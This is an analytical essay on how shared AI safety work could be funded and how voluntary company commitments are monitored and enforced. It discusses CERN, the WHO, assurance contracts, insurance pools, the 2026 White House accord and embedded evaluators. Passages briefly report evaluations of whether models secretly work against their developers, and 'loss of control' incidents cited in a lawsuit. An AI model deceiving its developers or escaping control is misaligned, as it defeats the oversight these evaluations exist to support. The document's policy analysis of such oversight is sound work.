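CERN's member countries normally share its costs in proportion to their national incomes. No member has to pay more than 25% of the total, and the council can reduce a member's share in special circumstances. Each member has one vote on the council. A member can leave after giving notice, and the others can expel one that fails to meet its obligations. Only Yugoslavia and Spain have left, both in the 1960s, and Spain rejoined in 1983.

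CERN publishes its results, so countries that pay nothing can read them. Members still pay, partly because they get things that outsiders mostly can't, including a vote on what to build, most of the staff jobs and most of the equipment contracts. Its accelerators are also too expensive for most European countries to build alone, so a government that wants its physicists to help design and run one has little choice but to share it with others.

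AI safety doesn't fully meet that last condition. In the ten-state example, State A would buy 100 units of safety work alone, and the efficient amount is 230. If a treaty required 230 units but capped State A's share at 25%, State A would pay $57.5 million and the other nine $172.5 million. The nine already get the first 100 units free, so they would gain only about $108 million from the treaty and end up about $64 million worse off than if State A acted alone. A cap on the largest payer suits a project that nobody would build alone, such as a very large research centre, but it suits testing less well because Britain is already paying for it.

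WHO members owe assessed contributions based largely on their ability to pay, but in recent years these have supplied less than a fifth of its income. The WHO has therefore relied on voluntary gifts from governments, foundations and others for the rest, and donors have earmarked most of that money for particular purposes.

Earmarking limits what a body can do, though sometimes less than it appears to. An AI testing agency might receive $20 million in dues and $80 million in gifts, with $70 million of the gifts tied to specific risks. The agency can then choose how to spend only $30 million. But if one donor gives $10 million for testing biological risks, and the agency had already planned to spend $10 million of its own money on them, it can move that money elsewhere and the earmark changes nothing. Earmarks do have an effect when donors all favour the same subject. For example, several governments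 might pay for tests of cyberattacks while nobody pays for staff to check the results.

In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to raise their dues in steps until they covered half of the core budget. But members don't always pay their dues. The United States, historically the largest contributor, left the WHO in January 2026 while still owing more than $100 million, and other states have few ways to collect such a debt from a powerful country. The WHO had already cut its proposed budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth before the United States left.

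Organisations that rely on voluntary contributions can use a formula too. The UN Environment Programme suggests how much each country should pay into its main fund, based initially on the formula for the UN's regular budget, but countries may ignore the suggestion. Suggested shares let governments see what their partners consider fair and make it easier to spot a country that gives little. The network of AI institutes could adopt such a scale without a treaty, though it would first need a common budget.

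### A joint laboratory for AI safety

CERN has inspired several proposals for AI. One is the AI Safety Project, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes as a joint research project with cheap licences for members. It would have engineers, large amounts of computing power, and access to advanced models under agreements with their developers. The US and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start it, because other countries are less worried about the risks.

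The paper describes the project as a way to overcome underfunding through "collective contribution" but doesn't say how members would divide the cost. It expresses more concern about two other scarce inputs, one of which is safety researchers. They may do better work inside the companies that build the models, and a central laboratory could draw them away. The paper suggests joint appointments as a partial answer.

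Model access may be harder to obtain. Developers may refuse it because researchers could copy the model or learn how to build a similar one. But testers can do much of their work by sending a model questions, as any customer does. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the model itself, but an older one may be good enough. A project limited to these kinds of work would require less from developers, but it couldn't examine the inside of the newest models, where new dangers are most likely to appear.

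RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) finds many overlapping and competing descriptions of what a "CERN for AI" would do and sorts them into five concepts. It proposes comparing these concepts using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines an organisation's rivals, possible new competitors, substitutes for its product, suppliers and customers.

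This tool points to two weaknesses that a safety laboratory would have to a greater degree than CERN. First, the laboratory's most important suppliers would be the companies that sell advanced chips and the developers that control access to models, and it would also be studying some of those developers. Second, national institutes and company research teams would offer substitutes. A government could leave the laboratory and still get much of what it wanted from its own institute, whereas no member of CERN has its own Large Hadron Collider.

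### Insurance that pays for research

Insurers have a commercial reason to fund safety research, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that this incentive could correct some of the AI industry's underinvestment in safety, but only if governments make developers buy a particular kind of insurance. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though that company didn't fund the research.

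Trout would require the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The rule would encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. It would forbid "pure captives", insurers owned by the only company they insure, because they pass no risk to anyone else.

The case for a single insurer rests on the same spillover that discourages developers from paying for research. If a $30 million research programme would reduce the expected claims against each of five developers by $10 million, no developer would gain by funding it alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. An insurer that covered all five would save $50 million in claims, a net gain of $20 million, so it would fund the programme alone, as a privileged member of a group would.

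The pool would still fund too little research. An insurer pays claims only up to the policy's limit. If an accident would cause $500 billion of damage and the policy pays at most $10 billion, the other $490 billion doesn't affect the insurer's decisions. Insurance also creates moral hazard: a developer may take less care if someone else will pay for its accidents. Trout counts on the insurer to offset this by monitoring its customers, charging riskier ones more and refusing to cover the worst. That is difficult when nobody has enough data on AI catastrophes to price them.

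He doesn't expect such a pool to form by itself, so it would depend on a law. One country can impose that law on its own developers, but foreign developers would get any published research without paying premiums. A country with a large market could also require insurance from every company that sells AI there, including foreign ones. That would put pressure on foreign companies that need those customers, much like the trade penalties in the proposals for certifying countries.

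### Matching funds

A sponsor that matches other countries' contributions may have to be very generous. Consider ten countries that each gain $0.30 from every $1 that anyone spends on shared testing. The total gain is $3, but a country that gives $1 alone gets back only $0.30. If a sponsor adds *m* dollars for every dollar given, the country's return is:

0.30 × (1 + *m*)

A one-for-one match raises a country's return on each dollar it gives from $0.30 to $0.60, so a self-interested country still gives nothing. The sponsor has to add more than $2.33 per dollar before the country gains from giving, and at that rate the sponsor covers about 70% of the cost. Matching costs the sponsor little only when countries were already close to contributing.

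The ten countries could match one another's contributions instead of relying on an outside sponsor. If each promised to add $0.26 to every dollar another country gave, a country that gave $1 would attract $2.34 from the other nine. The total of $3.34 would be worth just over $1 to that country, so it would have a small incentive to give.

Between states, matching depends on nine promises that no court will enforce. If a country suspects that two of the nine will default, it expects only $1.82 in matching money and a return of about $0.85 for each dollar it gives, so it gives nothing. Parliaments also approve budgets one year at a time, and few would authorise an uncapped promise that grows with other countries' contributions. A capped promise is easier to approve but stops working once contributions reach the cap.

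Governments can also cheat by relabelling existing spending. A country that already spends $10 million a year on testing might declare it a new contribution and attract $23 million or more in matching money without doing anything extra. To prevent this, the sponsor would have to know what the country would have spent without matching, which is largely guesswork. Matching therefore works best for a narrow, new activity on which countries clearly spent nothing before.

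### Assurance contracts

Crowdfunding websites use assurance contracts, so backers pay only if enough others pledge. This protects backers from wasting money on a project that misses its funding goal, but doesn't give them a reason to pledge if they expect it to miss the goal.

In 1998 the American economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version, the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser promises a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. In the example of the ten countries whose shared tests would cost $100 million and be worth $30 million to each, each country can pledge $10 million. The organiser collects the money only if all ten pledge, and otherwise pays $1 million to each country that did. The table shows one country's gain in millions of dollars.

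| What the other nine do | It pledges, ordinary contract | It pledges, dominant contract | It refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pledge | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| At least one refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the ordinary contract, a country that expects another to refuse gets nothing either way and may not bother to pledge. Under Tabarrok's version, pledging is a dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the others do. If all ten countries see this and pledge, the organiser pays no bonus. Its largest loss is $9 million, when nine pledge and one refuses, so a foundation could guarantee a $100 million project with a fairly small reserve. Tabarrok imagined that an entrepreneur might even profit. If each country pledged $11 million, the organiser would keep $10 million and each country would still gain $19 million.

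Between governments, the contract has the same weakness as a minimum participation clause. If one country refuses, the other nine can collect their bonuses and then build the tests without it. A country that expects this gains more by refusing, even with the bonus, because it gets $30 million if it refuses and $20 million if it accepts.

If every country must pledge, the plan also fails when one of them values the tests at $8 million, because that country will never pledge $10 million. The organiser can lower the threshold to eight countries paying $12.5 million each, but then a country that expects eight others to pledge gains $17.5 million by joining them and $30 million by staying out. Each country then has to guess whether the plan will fail without its pledge.

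Collecting the money is an easier problem. Within a country, a court can force people to honour their pledges. States can instead deposit the money with a trusted bank before the deadline, and the bank can return it if the plan fails. This suits a single purchase, such as a set of tests or a computing centre. Annual running costs would require a new contract every year, each with the same risk that a state holds out.

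*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies an assurance contract to AI companies. Under a Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, companies promise to give a large part of any extraordinary future profits to good causes. In the 2021 paper's version, the promise takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so no company weakens its position by signing early.

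In their model, the company that wins the race to build transformative AI cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. With full information, its level of safety, which is the chance of avoiding a disaster, is:

safety = lead ÷ (*k* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

Here *e* measures how much companies dislike losing to a rival, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster, and *k* is the share of that dislike that remains under the clause. Without a clause, *k* is 1, and a company with a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 25%. If all companies pledge half of the prize to causes they like fairly well (a dislike of 0.2 on the same scale), losing matters less, so *k* falls to about 0.56 and safety rises to 45%.

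Bova and colleagues find that joining benefits companies in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. The main doubt is whether the winner would pay, since, as they acknowledge, a company that made such profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The clause would also fund research too late, because the money arrives only after somebody has built the system that the research should have made safer. Its benefit comes from slowing the race, and shared testing would need another source of money in the meantime.

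### One rich state or many contributors

The original argument concluded only that voluntary frameworks can't make anyone contribute. They can still fund shared work, as several of these arrangements show. Rival companies and philanthropists paid for the AI Safety Fund with no legal duty to do so, and independent researchers did the work. The WHO has raised billions of dollars in voluntary contributions, although as a treaty organisation with a permanent staff it had an advantage that AI bodies lack.

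The Alignment Project is the best counterexample from AI, because it combines money or support from Britain, Canada and Australia with gifts from companies and charities. But it is partly a British project, since AISI manages it and two of its other backers, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, are British public bodies funded by DSIT. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It is unclear from the public figures how much of the rest is British, and therefore whether the coalition could survive without Britain.

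AISI and the British-funded safety report show only that one rich state can pay for work that others use. They fit the theory of privileged groups, so they are weak evidence about whether a framework can get several states to share a cost. The network of institutes and NIST's consortium show that organisations will contribute labour when the work also serves their own purposes. But neither has a common budget or a public account of what each member has done, so neither is evidence of shared funding.

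CERN's members have a legal duty to pay for as long as they belong, so its record doesn't show whether purely voluntary funding would work. The record is still encouraging, because states chose to join, can leave, and have paid for seven decades for knowledge that they give away. Moderately binding dues may therefore be enough to sustain a long research programme if members also get contracts, jobs and a say in the work.

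Voluntary pooling of money in AI still seems small. The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have together raised about £35 million since 2023, some of it from the British government. Under its planned budget, AISI would spend that much in seven months.

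## Monitoring and enforcing voluntary promises

A company that promises to admit outside auditors and then keeps them out may have broken no law, but customers can leave, rivals can drop their own promises, and a legislature can turn the promise into a legal duty. The penalty premise, that a voluntary framework can punish members only by withholding its own benefits, omits these consequences. They follow only if someone notices the broken promise and makes the effort to respond.

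### What enforcement requires

Enforcing a promise requires an obligation specific enough that it can be clearly broken, a way for someone to detect the breach, and someone willing to impose a consequence even when doing so burdens them too. For example, a customer who leaves has to find another supplier, and a government that sues has to pay its lawyers.

A company that is thinking of breaking a promise faces roughly this calculation:

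expected penalty = chance that someone notices × chance that someone then acts × loss if they do

Suppose a company would save $20 million by breaking a promise and lose $100 million in a public scandal. If outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing and a 30% chance of then acting, the expected penalty is $15 million, so breaking the promise pays. Inspectors who raised the chance of noticing to 90% would raise the expected penalty to $27 million, and the company would do better to keep its word. But if nobody ever acted, the inspectors would make no difference. Vague wording lowers the chance of action, because the company can reply that it understood the promise differently.

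### What companies did after promising

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple joined them in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism for checking whether the companies kept their commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team then resolved their disagreements.

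The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
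| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 23% |

The best result overstates what the companies did, because half of them didn't make models that produce sound or images, and many therefore earned the points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which was still the highest score for any commitment.

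The worst result is for the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to copy the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, because they give Palantir zero in the text but full marks in their tables. Both figures are lower than any other average they report.

The information-sharing score combines an easy step with a hard one. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum because they belonged to NIST's consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for giving the government information that wasn't already public. Every company also reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them. Companies seem to have kept the promises that required little of them, much as Downs and colleagues would expect governments to do with treaties.

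A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company might protect its model weights well but have good reason not to describe how. The two scorers also disagreed at first on almost a quarter of their 480 judgements, partly because the commitments were vague. It is hard to say, for example, how much a company must do to "protect children".

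The study also does not establish how much the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, about six months after making such promises, companies publish a report explaining what they did differently as a result.

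The Seoul commitments of 2024 are harder to assess because the main promise was to publish a plan for severe risks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) judged twelve companies' plans against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. Among other gaps, companies generally hadn't quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified what capabilities would make them pause development.

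Many developers published plans, as they had promised, but the plans were weak. The 65 criteria go beyond what the companies agreed to at Seoul, so a low score isn't evidence of a breach. The score also measures only the written plan, not whether the company follows it.

### Who pays to punish

Economists have tested in the laboratory whether people will pay to punish free riders. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put volunteers into groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens a round. Each token contributed to a shared project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor took a net loss of 0.6.

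In some rounds the game ended there. In others, players saw what each member had contributed and could then pay to punish other members by reducing their earnings. Contributions sank towards zero in the rounds without punishment. Allowing punishment raised them to nearly the full 20 tokens in groups that stayed together, and kept them much higher than they were without it even when the groups changed every round.

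In practice, players did punish each other, and they took the most from those who had contributed least. This is surprising because selfish players shouldn't punish anyone in the last round, when it is too late to change anybody's behaviour. Other players could foresee this and ignore the threat, so by the same logic nobody would punish in the round before, and so on back to the first.

Players can also leave punishment to others. Suppose one player spends 2 tokens on punishing a free rider, who then contributes 10 more. Each of the other three players, including the punisher, gains 4 tokens. The punisher's net gain is 2 tokens, but it would have been 4 if another player had done the punishing. Someone who contributes to the good but leaves the punishing to others is called a second-order free rider. A state that keeps trading with a country that others are trying to exclude is in the same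 position.

The experiment shows that second-order free riding isn't inevitable among individuals, but it is weak evidence about states, for several reasons:

- **Visibility.** The players saw exactly what everyone had contributed. A government can't easily see what happens inside a foreign laboratory.
- **Power.** Every player could punish every other at the same price. Punishing the United States or China costs a small country far more than punishing another small country.
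- **Revenge.** The players couldn't tell who had punished them. States know who imposed a sanction and can retaliate.
- **Motive.** People spent their own money, often in anger. A finance minister has to justify the cost to colleagues and voters, who may not be angry at all.

Punishment can also hit the wrong people. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment in 16 cities, and in some of them players often punished those who had contributed generously. Governments do sometimes impose costly sanctions, so the second-order problem isn't hopeless between states either. But those sanctions tend to be over wars and weapons, and a missed payment for safety tests would probably provoke less anger.

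### A model in which only broken promises are punished

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens if developers may decline to make a promise but are punished if they make one and break it. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer pays for precautions in every round. A reckless one skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. The first to finish takes the prize, and they split it if they tie.

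Two careful developers get half the prize each. Two reckless ones also get half, but they finish *s* times sooner, so per round they earn *s* times as much if they avoid disaster. When the prize is very large, both are therefore better off careful if:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

Each may still be tempted to cheat, because a reckless developer takes the whole prize from a careful rival. If a developer thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or reckless, it will choose care only if:

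*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Han and colleagues mostly set *s* at 1.5, which puts the two thresholds at about 33% and 78%. The dilemma arises between these thresholds, where both developers would gain from being careful but tend to end up reckless.

In the model, developers can then promise each other to be careful. A promise takes effect only if both make it. If one refuses, the other is generally reckless too, so refusing has a downside. If a developer promises and then cheats, its rival can slow it down, but the rival also loses some speed by doing so.

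The developers learn by copying whoever does best. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy comes to be making a promise, keeping it and punishing those who break theirs. In the upper part, most developers are careful without promising anything. When the risk is below 33%, most openly refuse to promise and race ahead.

These results depend on effective punishment. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers make promises and break them. The model also includes developers that keep their promises but never punish, which Han and colleagues call second-order free riders. When an outside institution punishes instead, this problem disappears and the results are similar, though a weaker penalty prevents less recklessness in the dilemma range.

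The model's main weakness for AI safety is its assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. Han and colleagues call recklessness "collectively preferred" when the risk is below 33%, but they count only the two developers' gains. If a disaster also harmed the public, recklessness would be undesirable at much lower levels of risk, and letting developers refuse to promise would be a flaw. The model also assumes that a developer always sees when its rival has cheated. Its promises are voluntary only at the start, since Han and colleagues suggest enforcing them through legal contracts.

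### The White House accord of September 2026

The White House accord has no comparable penalty. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls watch what models can do and how they behave in training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems.
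2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The promise to use an outside auditor is clearer than many of the 2023 commitments, since a company either has one or doesn't, but it is less clear what the auditor should look for. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common testing method and establishes no government-appointed auditor, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

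Observation is weaker still, because the auditors report to the company's board and none of the four layers sends their findings to the public or to the other signatories. Reporting to the board has some value, since a board can dismiss executives who ignore an auditor, but its members owe their main duty to the company rather than to outsiders its models might harm.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes this as a light regulatory approach amid growing calls for stricter rules. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February 2027, and could recommend stronger measures.

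When the companies set their first deadlines in December, they also agreed to form their internal teams and announce a process for their controls by the end of 2026. CNA reports that the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, which is weaker than the promise to have minimum standards in place by the same day. The dates make it easier to see whether a company is late, but not whether its controls are any good.

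### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Two of the six companies have gone further and let outsiders work in their offices. In September 2026, before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" as well.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the purpose of independent evaluators. The company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study the private evidence and publish their conclusions. This makes part of what a company knows a public good without disclosing the rest.

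| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Accenture, a consultancy | Anthropic | Model tests and whether models behave as intended | Early stage, with limited access |
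| Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings | OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | One run in the first phase |
| Transluce, a research organisation | OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks |

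METR's monitoring arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

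Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises more doubts, because an evaluator that wants to keep a valuable partner has a reason to be lenient. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners argued that evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

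OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the four evaluators. They include some respected critics, but several researchers thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

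Apollo's terms show that an evaluator can have access to information it isn't free to publish. If an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo has also secured the right to describe publicly the conditions it worked under, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether an evaluator had looked for a problem and found none or had been unable to look.

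In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met the accord but not Altman's earlier pledge. That seems fair, because the accord requires only an independent evaluator, whereas Altman pledged "employee-like access", which is specific enough for outsiders to compare with what OpenAI delivered. So far the consequence has been criticism, though Mowshowitz also welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes more political pressure behind the programme, as OpenAI itself linked the assessments to the accord.

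Evaluators help monitor companies, but they can't fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. Companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back may hesitate to publish its harshest findings. Having several evaluators with secure funding would reduce this risk. But independent monitoring is itself a public good, and customers, governments and rival developers would each prefer that someone else pay for it. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. This would protect the non-profits' independence from the company but leave the cost to donors.

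### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also escape a promise by changing it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had eased the restrictions to avoid slowing its development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

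The old promise was quite clear, and outsiders might have noticed a breach. But Anthropic could change its own policy without any other party's agreement. Similarly, a state that leaves a treaty before compliance becomes burdensome never appears in the record as a violator. A compliance study starting in March 2026 would compare Anthropic's conduct with the new policy and might find no violations.

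A respectable argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while its rivals continue, it falls behind and the danger may hardly fall, especially if the rivals are less careful. A promise to pause whenever the others do would have dealt with this problem, but the leading developers had no such agreement. Anthropic's new condition depends instead on its lead over rivals, and in a close race, any company's lead might not be large enough for the condition to apply.

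The new policy does commit Anthropic to publishing risk reports, which METR and SecureBio have since reviewed. Observers may therefore know more about the dangers of its models than they did under the old policy, but have less reason to expect the company to stop because of them.

Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than pausing. Evaluators take up some staff time and may cause embarrassment, while a pause during a close race could lose the developer its market position. Companies have unsurprisingly been readier to promise access, and their record with evaluators is weak evidence of whether they would keep a promise to pause.

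### How a promise becomes a legal duty

Domestic law can attach consequences to broken promises, which voluntary frameworks do not. It also reduces second-order free riding, because taxpayers fund regulators and prosecutors whose job is to act on breaches.

A public promise can have legal effects even if no law required the company to make it. US law forbids companies from deceiving consumers, so a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may face action from the Federal Trade Commission. The commission opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers in 2026. Vague promises are again harder to enforce, because it is difficult to prove that a company deceived anyone by promising to take safety seriously.

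California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan much like those promised at Seoul. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may still change its plan, even to weaken it, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

California also sued a leading developer, OpenAI, in November 2026. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. The courts have yet to decide whether he is right, but OpenAI will have to respond to the lawsuit whether or not it belongs to any voluntary framework.

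Illinois's audit law makes outside review a legal duty, while the White House accord leaves it to the companies' goodwill. Under the law, a company couldn't stop being audited because it found its auditor inconvenient.

The European Union has the widest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their models. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

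The EU combines these duties with a voluntary code of practice. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it meets the law. One that refuses still has the same legal duties if it wants to sell its models in Europe, and must show in some other way that it meets them.

Given the American state laws and the EU's powers, the penalty premise is too strong as a claim about companies. A developer that breaks a public promise may face a regulator, a prosecutor or a large fine, none of which depends on excluding it from anything. A company deciding whether to keep its promise will care about the size of the penalty, whatever its source. A defender of the premise could still say that it holds strictly, because the law imposes these penalties and the framework does not.

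None of this makes states pay for shared safety work, because the duties fall on developers. A legislature can require developers to test their own models, publish the results or pay a levy towards public research, and other countries will share the benefit. But California can't charge France for safety tests, and France can't make the United States raise the budget of its testing centre. EU members do have to help fund the Commission's work on AI through their assessed contributions to the EU budget. That duty comes from the EU's treaties and budget rules, which took decades to build, and it doesn't bind countries outside the EU.

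A government that promises other countries it will fund shared tests could write that promise into its own law. Its courts might then enforce the payments, but a later parliament could repeal the law. Other governments could do little except protest, cut their own contributions or withhold something else.

### A first stage or a substitute for law

Defenders of voluntary rules often present them as a first stage before legislation. Governments don't yet know which safety measures work, and a law passed too early might lock in the wrong ones. Under a voluntary framework, companies can try different methods, and legislators can later require the best. The 2023 commitments were meant to last only until regulations covering the same issues took effect. California's law on safety plans and the EU's code both built on practices that companies had begun voluntarily, and the signatories of the White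 House accord accepted that it might make sense to turn their measures into law.

The opposing argument is that voluntary rules reduce the demand for binding ones. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett made it about pollution in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies voluntarily cut pollution just enough that campaigners no longer find it worthwhile to push for a law.

Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 million to the public, but campaigners would have to spend $40 million to get it passed. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth $61 million, the law would add only $39 million, so the campaigners give up. The public is still slightly better off, since it gets $61 million instead of a net $60 million. But if campaigners can't check the companies' claims, they may stop lobbying in return for measures worth very little, which would leave the public worse off.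 Weak monitoring therefore makes a delay in passing the law more harmful.

Events since the accord fit both views. Trump endorsed self-policing when pressure for regulation was growing, as the critics would expect. But he opposed new AI rules anyway, so Congress might have passed nothing even without the accord. Within weeks, though, the head of his task force was considering mandatory incident reports.

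A deadline in the original agreement would help separate the two cases. If a voluntary rule expires on a fixed date unless a legislature has replaced or renewed it, companies can't rely on it indefinitely, and lawmakers have a reason to review the results. The dates set on 3 December apply only to the companies' own preparations, and no date obliges the White House or Congress to decide whether those preparations were enough.
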